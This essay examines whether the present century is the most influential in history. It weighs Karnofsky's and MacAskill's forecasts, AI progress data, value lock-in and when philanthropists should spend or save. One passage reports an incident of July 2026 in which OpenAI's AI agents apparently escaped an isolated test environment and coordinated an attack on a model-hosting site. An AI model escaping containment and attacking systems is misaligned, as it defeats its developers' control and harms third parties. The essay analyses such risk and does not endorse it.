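In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky asks how good a forecast has to be before anyone should take it seriously. He defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and in particular systems that could do essentially all the human work of advancing science and technology. He gives it about a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100. If it arrives, he sees at least a 50 per cent chance that humans will soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he sees at least a 50 per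 cent chance that whatever replaces them will be able to create a stable civilisation across the galaxy for billions of years. Multiplying the first two figures gives 33 per cent, and including the third gives 17 per cent. These are close to the 15 to 30 per cent chance he gives to this being the most important century "in one sense or another".

Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on which ancestors count as human. If the future is as long as the past, the prior chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

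His next step, which does not mention AI, is that we are among the earliest people in a future that long. For most of the past, there were very few humans and their technology hardly accumulated. Civilisation is about 10,000 years old, and people have already built computers and begun exploring the solar system. Karnofsky therefore finds it reasonable to expect the launch of a stable galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100,000 years, or to give it a 10 per cent chance of happening within 10,000. Either way, each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important one for the launch. He reckons this is still about 100 times too low to support his conclusion. Raising a probability of 1 in 1,000 to between 15 and 30 per cent requires a Bayes factor of about 180 to 430.

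He then points out how recently AI research began. Davidson's estimates use only how long people have been trying to build general AI, how much labour and computing power they have put in, and their lack of success so far. His best guesses are 13 per cent by 2060 and 20 per cent by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35 per cent for 2100. Raising 20 per cent to Karnofsky's two-thirds takes a Bayes factor of only 8, and two medical trials of the kind MacAskill describes would provide that much evidence.

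The largest step in this argument does not depend on evidence about AI. The probability rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, a factor of 10,000, because we live early in a long history. MacAskill accepts that reason, and his own final range of 0.1 to 1 per cent starts at the same 1 in 1,000. Moving from that range to Karnofsky's conclusion would take a Bayes factor between 17 and 430. Evidence that strong is hard to get, but it is sometimes found.

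Davidson's estimates help less with this remaining gap than they seem to, because they concern when AI will arrive, not how much will depend on it. Combining a 20 per cent chance of arrival with Karnofsky's two judgments of 50 per cent gives a 5 per cent chance that this century launches a lasting galactic civilisation, which is fifty times the 1 in 1,000 he reached by the other route. Keeping both the 20 per cent and the 1 in 1,000 would mean lowering the combined probability of the two judgments from 25 per cent to 0.5 per cent. We can't determine which of those figures is right from a forecast of when AI will arrive.

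Karnofsky also addresses a common ground for doubt: transformative AI might imply economic growth of 100 per cent a year or more, while the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries. He finds this a good reason to be sceptical of arrival by 2036. But growth has mostly sped up over the whole of economic history, and a model that extends this pattern projects explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Its author warns that the model cannot fully account for a change as sudden as the industrial revolution, so these dates are rough.

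The other doubt, that people have always expected thinking machines soon, may be overstated. A review of past forecasts found that expectations peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial software for narrow tasks. If the review is right, there have been fewer false alarms about AI than people suppose, and a new prediction that it is near is somewhat stronger evidence. Karnofsky discloses that this review, like the reports on growth and Davidson's work, came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation he helped to run.

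### The data on AI progress

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse (2025), presented much of the evidence whose absence he had complained about in his chapter three years earlier. The computing power used to train leading AI models had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. Improvements after the main training run, such as teaching models to use tools or to reason at greater length, added perhaps another factor of three, on an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic. These factors multiply to about 40, which the paper states more cautiously as over 30. In early 2023, the best models did little better than guessing on a set of hard science questions, but two years later they outscored people with doctorates in the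 subjects.

The paper also describes how AI could speed up technological progress. Total human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI grows more than 500 times faster. As an illustration, if AI did a hundredth as much research as humans and its output multiplied by 25 each year, it would do a quarter as much as humans after one year and about six times as much after two. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that advanced AI is likely to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

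These empirical data address part of the complaint about informal arguments, but they are less certain than a single growth rate suggests. For 2022 to 2024, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the yearly growth in training computation runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold, partly because companies don't publish the figures. Most of the data also measure inputs to AI rather than outputs. According to the paper, progress is likely to be fast where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics, and much slower in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow and expensive.

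Forecasts of when general AI will arrive have not moved steadily in one direction either. In February 2025, according to the paper, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in mid-2030. By July 2026, the forecast in the site's list of questions was October 2032. The expected date moved more than two years later during those 17 months, even though AI improved a great deal.

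Changes in the forecast arrival date of an AI system matter less to whether we live at a pivotal time than they do to an investor. A system that arrives in 2032 or 2050 still arrives this century, in the lifetimes of most people now alive. The expected delay would have to be many decades to count much against the claim that we live at a pivotal time.

### What proof of arrival would be worth

The case that we are influential because of AI rests on three claims: transformative AI is near, its arrival will determine the long-run future, and people now can steer it. Almost all the data concern how near transformative AI is, but our influence depends on whether we can steer it.

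If AI is the only thing that could make our time pivotal, evidence that AI is coming can raise the probability that our time is pivotal only by a limited factor. Even if the evidence is conclusive, that factor is at most one divided by the earlier probability that AI would arrive. The limit is 5 with Davidson's probability of 20 per cent and 1.5 with Karnofsky's two-thirds. A fivefold increase would raise a prior of 1 in 100 million to only 1 in 20 million.

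A very low prior has strange implications when applied to AI. Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of transformative AI this century, but only a 1 in 100 million chance that it will make us pivotal, has to believe that even if such AI came, the odds would be 20 million to one against its giving us a decisive influence over a vast future. Nobody has grounds for that much confidence about the effects of a technology that doesn't yet exist. The mistake is to combine probabilities based on different information. The 1 in 100 million is for someone who has no idea when they live, whereas a person who arrives at 20 per cent knows that it is the twenty-first century and that AI research began in 1956.

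### Will the arrival of AI fix the future?

Sempere (2023), in *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, points out that even an accurate forecast of when AI will exceed human abilities doesn't show that the dangers of a vastly superhuman system will appear at the same time. He thinks AI might meet any definition of general intelligence precise enough to forecast and still not change the world very much, even if earlier generations would have taken it for magic. The industrial revolution was transformative in this limited way, changing nearly everyone's life without settling what would happen for the next billion years.

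An AI revolution might be followed by others just as large. If ten such revolutions, including this one, lie between us and a stable civilisation across the galaxy, and each is equally likely to be the decisive one, the chance that it is ours is 1 in 10. Even someone certain that AI will transform this century would still need to divide by a similar number to estimate the chance that this revolution is the decisive one.

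Someone can believe that artificial general intelligence is near without worrying that AI will cause human extinction. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk introduces Kaplan, an entrepreneur and AI expert, as someone who thinks we may already have something like artificial general intelligence. Yet Kaplan considers extinction through AI about as worrying as an alien invasion, and says the idea comes mainly from science fiction. He regards biological warfare, and possibly nuclear war, as the real threats.

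Mounk asked Kaplan about the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents got out of an isolated test environment and coordinated an attack on a site that hosts AI models. Kaplan is less alarmed by it than many people are. The incident is good evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of their systems, but much weaker evidence that they will one day lose it permanently. We should expect early accidents like this one whether AI eventually escapes human control for good or developers are careless now and learn to contain it later, so the incident's Bayes factor between those two futures can't be large.

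Kaplan's doubts concern extinction, and AI might settle the future without killing anyone. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research group where he now works, MacAskill describes how a dominant country or company could make a constitution permanent:

- It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
- It gives the system the power to enforce it, for example by building every military and police robot to obey.
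- It stores copies of the system in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
- From time to time it reloads the original to check that later versions still have the same goals.

Until now, values have kept changing because rulers die, children do not fully inherit their parents' beliefs, and subjects rebel. An AI system does not age, and its owners could design its successors to share its values. MacAskill asks us to imagine Stalin copying his mind into every member of the Politburo, the police and the army. He answers the objection that history has always been in flux by pointing out that a ball on a roulette wheel also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot.

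This case for lock-in is more detailed than the ones he criticised in 2022, but it is the same kind of argument. Nobody has observed any of the steps at the scale he describes, and the first assumes that people can reliably give an advanced AI system the goal they intend. Rapid progress in AI makes some of the steps more feasible, but it does not show that anyone will take all of them or that a system built to last for ever would actually do so.

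However, human extinction may affect the long-run future less than people assume. MacAskill thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both figures are 50 per cent, there would be no later civilisation in only a quarter of the cases where humans die out. His estimate of the value of preventing our extinction could therefore fall by 75 per cent, if these other civilisations would be as good as ours. That reduction is large for a donor but very small compared with the differences between priors, which are factors of millions.

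Thorstad's work on the time of perils is more damaging, because it found that high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. The hinge of history claim requires the danger from AI to pass soon, so evidence that AI is dangerous is not enough to support it. If AI brings a 20 per cent risk of extinction per century, humanity has a 64 per cent chance of surviving if the risk lasts for two centuries, and an 11 per cent chance if it lasts for ten. Measurements of AI progress can't establish which is more likely. The lock-in view can explain why the risk would fall, since an AI-enforced constitution could end the danger by preventing wars and rebellions, but only by assuming that lock-in will happen.

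### Can people now steer it?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that we can't leave some problems for advanced AI to solve. For instance, an agreement to share power after general AI arrives is feasible only if people work on it beforehand. Slow institutions also need time to prepare. They suggest spreading data centres and the supply of computer chips across democratic countries, building AI tools that help with collective decisions, and starting early on the legal status of digital beings and of property in space. If such measures work, people alive now have opportunities that later people won't.

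Some evidence suggests that a few people can affect how the world thinks about AI. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill recalls attending seminars in 2012 and 2013 for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He found them frustrating and expected them to have little effect. He now says he was wrong, and that the ideas have been enormously influential even among people who don't know where they came from. But to count as influential in MacAskill's sense, the participants must also have made a good future more likely, and nobody can yet check whether they did.

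Fast progress could reduce people's ability to steer it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological changes of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. An intelligence explosion might be the most pivotal period in history and still leave people too little time to understand what they were choosing. The people with the most influence could be those who prepared for it in the years just before.

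Values could also become permanent without anyone choosing them. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, objects that the book mixes up two processes. One is a takeover by an immortal power with fixed values. The other is competition between many groups in a stable universe, which could end with the fittest values being the most common. Whoever shaped the immortal power's values would have enormous influence, but competition might produce the same lasting values whatever anybody did today.

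Of the three propositions, nearness therefore has the most support, from measurements that did not exist or that few people had examined when MacAskill set out his argument. Detailed but untested arguments support the claim that AI will fix the course of the future. The support for the claim that people can steer the outcome is a list of plausible measures and one encouraging example. The evidence for nearness does not prove these other two claims, which needed evidence more.

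### MacAskill's later position

In the 2025 interview, Wiblin reminded MacAskill of his scepticism and asked what he thought now. MacAskill said that, for several reasons, he now takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. 80,000 Hours titled this part of the transcript "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history".

MacAskill had been comparing two ways of thinking, the outside view and the inside view. Taking the outside view means treating the present as a typical time and expecting broad trends to continue. Taking the inside view means reasoning from how things work, which sometimes leads people to predict that a broad trend will break. Early in 2020, anyone who took the exponential spread of the coronavirus seriously could see that ordinary life was about to change. In MacAskill's experience, people who reasoned this way were also right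 about the date of the vaccine, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI.

MacAskill admits that he kept no formal score of these forecasters' record, and the cases were not a random sample. The cases were also settled quickly, since a forecast about a vaccine can be checked within a year or two. Nobody will learn for a very long time whether our decisions shaped the next billion years. The record therefore gives him a fair reason to trust these forecasters on when AI will arrive, but much less reason to trust them on how long its effects will last. He also said that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, do not share many of his present views.

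His other main reason was the quality of the evidence. AI models were already doing fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, so he thought automating AI research was in sight. He also argued that the next five to ten years were special because AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. If spending on AI were 1 per cent of the economy and tripled every year, it would exceed the whole economy in a little over four years, so growth that fast cannot last long.

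This last argument repairs a weakness he had found in the argument from economic growth, which did not favour this century over others in the next few thousand years. A rapid, one-time increase in investment does favour the present decade, but only as the time when AI advances fastest. If the increase ends before anyone has built transformative AI, progress will slow, and the decisive moment could be much further away than the trend suggested.

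MacAskill gave Wiblin reasons but no new probability to replace his 0.1 to 1 per cent. He comes closest to giving a number in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, where he expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance here measures how widely possible futures differ in value, so a fall means events have partly settled how good the future will be. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or an AI takeover, such as a global concentration of power. Forethought's summary of the paper, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, adds that he is not very confident that such events will happen.

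An expected fall of a third is large for one century. The expected falls over all future centuries cannot add up to more than the whole, so at most two later centuries could settle as much as this one. MacAskill does not draw out the implication, but by that measure ours would be among the three most pivotal centuries still to come, even if civilisation lasts for ten million of them. That is hard to reconcile with an outside view on which this century is nothing special. But the measure concerns how much will be settled, not how much good a person can do, and MacAskill had always allowed that a time could be pivotal without its people being influential.

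He may now expect the peak of influence to be close but not yet here. *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (Forethought, October 2026), which he wrote with his colleague Mia Taylor, discusses the case for donors paying AI systems to do useful work once the intelligence explosion is under way. If a donation would do more good then than today, the most influential moment is still ahead, though by years rather than centuries.

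## What the improbability implies for action

MacAskill asks how influential we are because he wants to know whether altruists should spend their money now or save it. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Waiting that long uses up very little of a future that may last a billion years, so someone who cares about the whole of it has a strong reason to invest. They should spend now only if money can do far more good today than it will later.

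### The case for waiting

The 17,000-fold figure may overstate the gain, because other people will probably be richer too. MacAskill calculates that if investments grow one percentage point faster than the world economy, the fund's share of the economy rises only about sevenfold in 200 years. The larger figure is the better guide if the price of doing good stays the same, and the smaller if it rises with incomes, as it would for a donor who pays researchers.

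Later people may also make better decisions. Suppose you have a 60 per cent chance of choosing the right use for your money, and someone in the future has an 80 per cent chance. If the right choice does 1 unit of good and the wrong one does none, passing the money on raises its expected value from 0.6 to 0.8 units. But later opportunities could be worse. If you can do 1 unit of good today, and a future person has a 10 per cent chance of being able to do 2 units and a 90 per cent chance of being able to do only half a unit, the expected value of passing the money on is 0.65 units, so spending it now is better.

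MacAskill connects his question to the economist Philip Trammell's *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), which studies how donors should divide their resources between present and future projects. In the basic model, as MacAskill describes it, the good done at any time depends on how much donors spend, how quickly extra spending loses its value, and a scale factor that reflects the opportunities available. MacAskill calls this scale factor influentialness.

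Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, gives a formula for the simplest case, in which one person spreads a fixed budget over time and the opportunities never change. The best plan is to spend the same share of the remaining budget each year:

share = (*rγ* − *r* + *δ*)/*γ*

Here *r* is the yearly return on investments, *δ* is the yearly rate at which the spender discounts the future, and *γ* measures how quickly the returns to spending diminish. If *γ* is 1, doubling the amount spent halves the value of an extra pound. If *γ* is 2, doubling it cuts that value to a quarter.

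With a return of 5 per cent and a discount rate of 0.1 per cent, the spender should use 0.1 per cent of the budget each year if *γ* is 1, and about 2.6 per cent if *γ* is 2. If *γ* is ½, the formula gives a negative number and there is no best plan, because the spender can always do better by waiting longer. MacAskill doesn't think real donors would wait forever. He expects the growth of knowledge to slow eventually, and each generation that waits has less future left to improve.

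Saved money is also useless after extinction or a permanent lock-in. MacAskill leaves this risk out of influentialness because Trammell's model already includes it in the discount rate. In *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, Snodin finds this odd. A donor has to account for the risk either way. If *γ* is 1 and saved money has a 2 per cent chance of becoming useless each year, the donor should spend at least 2 per cent of the fund each year.

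Whether a donor should save also depends on what other donors do. Trammell's 2024 paper is mainly about two funders who support the same cause but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest settings, the impatient funder pays for everything up to a certain date and the patient one pays for everything after it. A patient donor can therefore have good reason to save even if the present is at least as influential as the future, because impatient donors are already paying for current work. If impatient donors control most of the money, a rule that forces everyone to spend a minimum share each year harms a small patient donor almost as much as confiscation would.

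### Comparing ourselves with the next thousand years

Mogensen points out that, for this decision, the influence of past people matters only as evidence about how influential later people will be. He also finds it unclear whether MacAskill is measuring the value of spending alone or how far it exceeds the value of investing. People in 1600 could probably do less good than we can, whether by spending or by investing, so they might have been less influential than us on the first measure but not on the second.

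The influence of people in the distant future affects what we should do now only if we can pass money on to them. MacAskill therefore considers a restricted claim, that we are among the most influential people living in the next 1,000 years. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, 130 billion more people would be born in that time. The eight billion people now alive would be about 1 in 17 of the total, so the prior chance of belonging to the most influential group of that size is also 1 in 17. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 16 would raise this to even odds, whereas the original claim required factors of millions or more.

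MacAskill replies that the restricted claim is still improbable and that there is less evidence for it, since people in 2200 may also live on a single planet and have fast growth. The objection is reasonable, but it depends on how the next few centuries will differ from this one, not on the trillions of people who may live after them.

He also warns against being certain that money can't last longer than 1,000 years. If a fund grew one percentage point faster than the economy for that long, its share of the world's wealth would rise about 21,000-fold, from a millionth to about 2 per cent, for example. Even a small chance of this could have a high expected value.

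### Does the argument also count against saving?

Shlegeris objected that such a fund would put its founder in an extraordinary position. If money can grow for thousands of years, people who invest early in history can do far more good than nearly everyone who comes later. Anyone who thinks we are probably not in a special position should therefore doubt that we can achieve so much by investing. In his view, the argument from improbability undermines saving as well as spending.

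MacAskill agreed that now is almost certainly not the best time in history to invest. People in the past could have earned returns for longer, and people in the future may know better how to set up a lasting foundation. But a donor who saves only needs to believe that investing now will do more good than spending now, which is a much weaker claim.

His example is a donor who has 70 years in which to give. If the donor's gifts are too small to run into diminishing returns, and the opportunities vary a lot from year to year, the donor should give everything in the single best year. That means saving in 69 years out of 70, or perhaps 67 if they have to spread the gifts out. The donor only needs to expect a better year later to justify saving, but must think this year is the best of the 70, or close to it, to justify giving now.

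This answers Shlegeris's point about ranking, but it doesn't depend on a vast future. The chance that a given year is the best of 70 is 1 in 70 even if humanity dies out in the 71st. Shlegeris was also right that saving for thousands of years requires believing that we have unusual power. He replied that MacAskill's donor must still think investing now does "wildly unusually much expected good", because nearly all the best opportunities are still to come.

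The donor also has to recognise the best year when it arrives. One reader asked what to do if the most attractive opportunity so far appeared in year 19. A standard rule for such choices is to let the first 26 of the 70 years pass, then act in the first year that is better than all of them. A donor who follows this rule picks the best year about 37 per cent of the time. In about another 37 per cent of cases, the donor misses the best year because it is among the first 26. The reader found it odd to distrust our judgment of today's opportunities while trusting that we will recognise better ones later.

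Spending can also help people find out when the best time to spend is. Another reader pointed out that without some money for AI safety research now, donors might never learn whether AI safety is a serious problem, and that patient donors lose everything if a catastrophe or lock-in comes before they give.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed another way to account for the improbability of great influence. Yudkowsky had described a stranger who asks for five dollars and promises to use magical powers to save an enormous number of lives. However unlikely the promise is, the stranger can name a number large enough to make paying seem worthwhile. Hanson replied that very few people can ever decide the fate of *N* others, so the prior probability that you are one of them should fall in proportion to 1/*N*. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty.

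The penalty cancels the size of the stakes. The table shows what happens when someone offers evidence with a Bayes factor of 1,000 that you can affect a given number of people.

| People at stake | Prior probability that you can affect them | Probability after the evidence | Expected number of people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| A trillion | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 1,000 |
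| A trillion trillion | 1 in a trillion trillion | 1 in a billion trillion | 1,000 |

In every row, the offer is better than a project that is sure to help 100 people and worse than one that is sure to help 10,000. Its value depends only on the strength of the evidence, until the evidence is strong enough to make the offer probable. Yudkowsky found it odd to care exactly as much about a trillion lives as about a billion when the evidence is equally strong, but he could not think of a better prior than one that penalises both leverage and complexity.

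Yudkowsky was more worried that the penalty would force people to reject strong evidence. Suppose the stranger promises to save a googolplex of lives (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros) and then tears open the sky to prove his powers. Someone who applies the penalty must still refuse to believe that he will save that many, because the chance that they hallucinated the whole experience is far greater than one in a googolplex. In a similar example from physics, a colleague finds simple equations for dark energy that fit all the telescope data, but the equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. Since people on Earth could prevent this future by destroying themselves, a physicist who applies the penalty must reject the equations, however well they fit.

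This problem does not arise for futures of the size that the known universe allows. Yudkowsky supposes, very roughly, that the galaxies within reach could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that the 100 billion people born so far are jointly responsible for whether those lives exist. If up to ten decisions of this importance can affect each life, the prior probability of being in such a position is 10 × 10^11 / 10^80, or 10^-68. To reach even odds, we need evidence with a Bayes factor of 10^68. Our ordinary experience of living on Earth is enough, because hardly any of those later lives would include that experience. Shulman's argument about bacteria likewise uses what we know about our situation to cancel the improbability.

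*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness?* defends a penalty on large effects as the most promising way to justify refusing the stranger. It concedes that people who adopt such a penalty may still take some gambles on very unlikely outcomes. The penalty therefore gives us a reason to ignore unsupported claims of enormous influence, but not those backed by strong evidence.

### When a small chance is enough

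In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill says that even if the chance that ours is the most influential time is only 0.1 per cent, we might still need to put significant resources into work on extinction and lock-in. Suppose ten billion people share equally in determining whether a trillion trillion others will live. Each person's share is 100 trillion lives, so a 0.1 per cent chance of being one of those people is worth 100 billion lives in expectation. If your work would then have only a one in a billion chance of saving your share, it still saves 100 lives in expectation.

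This calculation compares work for the distant future with doing nothing or with helping people today. It doesn't settle whether to spend now or save, because a donor who saves may also affect those trillion trillion lives. A small chance of living in the pivotal period may not be enough to justify spending now. Whether it is depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish.

To illustrate this, suppose the decisive moment is either now or 200 years from now, and one fund pays for all the work at both dates. Money spent at the wrong date achieves nothing, and savings grow 17,000-fold. Trammell's way of measuring diminishing returns then gives these answers:

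| How quickly returns diminish | Share to spend now if the chance that the moment is now is 0.1 per cent | Share if the chance is 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (*γ* = 0) | Nothing | Nothing |
| *γ* = 1 | 0.1 per cent | 30 per cent |
| *γ* = 2 | 81 per cent | 99 per cent |

In the bottom row, the fund's small savings will grow enough to supply the later date well, so most of the budget should go to the present even if the decisive moment is unlikely to be now. The difference between MacAskill's 0.1 per cent and the 30 per cent that many of his acquaintances would give matters most in the middle row. The model exaggerates the case for spending now in the bottom row because it treats a decisive moment with no funding as infinitely bad, when other donors and governments would probably spend something. Still, two people can agree on the chance that we live at the hinge of history and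 disagree completely about what to do with their money.

### How AI changes the choice

If AI will soon determine the future, a donor can't wait 200 years to give. The table shows how many times more good a pound spent today has to do than a pound spent later to justify spending it now, if returns do not diminish and savings earn 5 per cent.

| Years until the alternative date for spending | How many times more good a pound must do now |
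|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 11 |
| 200 | 17,000 |

In 2025 MacAskill took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. At a 5 per cent annual return, spending now is better than saving for five years if today's opportunities are at least about 30 per cent better than later ones, and no argument about trillions of future people can make that improbable. A high yearly risk of lock-in also favours spending now, even if nobody knows the date. A 4.8 per cent chance each year that saved money becomes useless would cancel the expected gain from a 5 per cent return.

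A short wait may still be worthwhile. Shlegeris thought people would be able to do more useful work on AI risk when advanced AI was closer, and suggested building up the field of AI safety in preparation. He distinguished this from accumulating resources for perhaps billions of years without a plan for using them. Ord had argued that someone who spends a decade on AI safety too early may find that they chose the wrong part of the problem, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway.

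MacAskill's recent work gives reasons for both spending and waiting. The preparations he and Moorhouse describe have to begin before advanced AI arrives, but the AI labour he and Taylor discuss might let each pound buy far more research later. A donor could fund the urgent preparations today and save the rest of their money for a few years, though those savings would be wasted if events moved too quickly or if money no longer gave its owner any influence.

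None of this establishes how much to spend now. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* notes that there is no simple model or empirical finding on how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. Donors can estimate how fast their investments will grow, but they have no comparable estimate of whether reducing the risk from AI by a given amount will cost more or less in five years.
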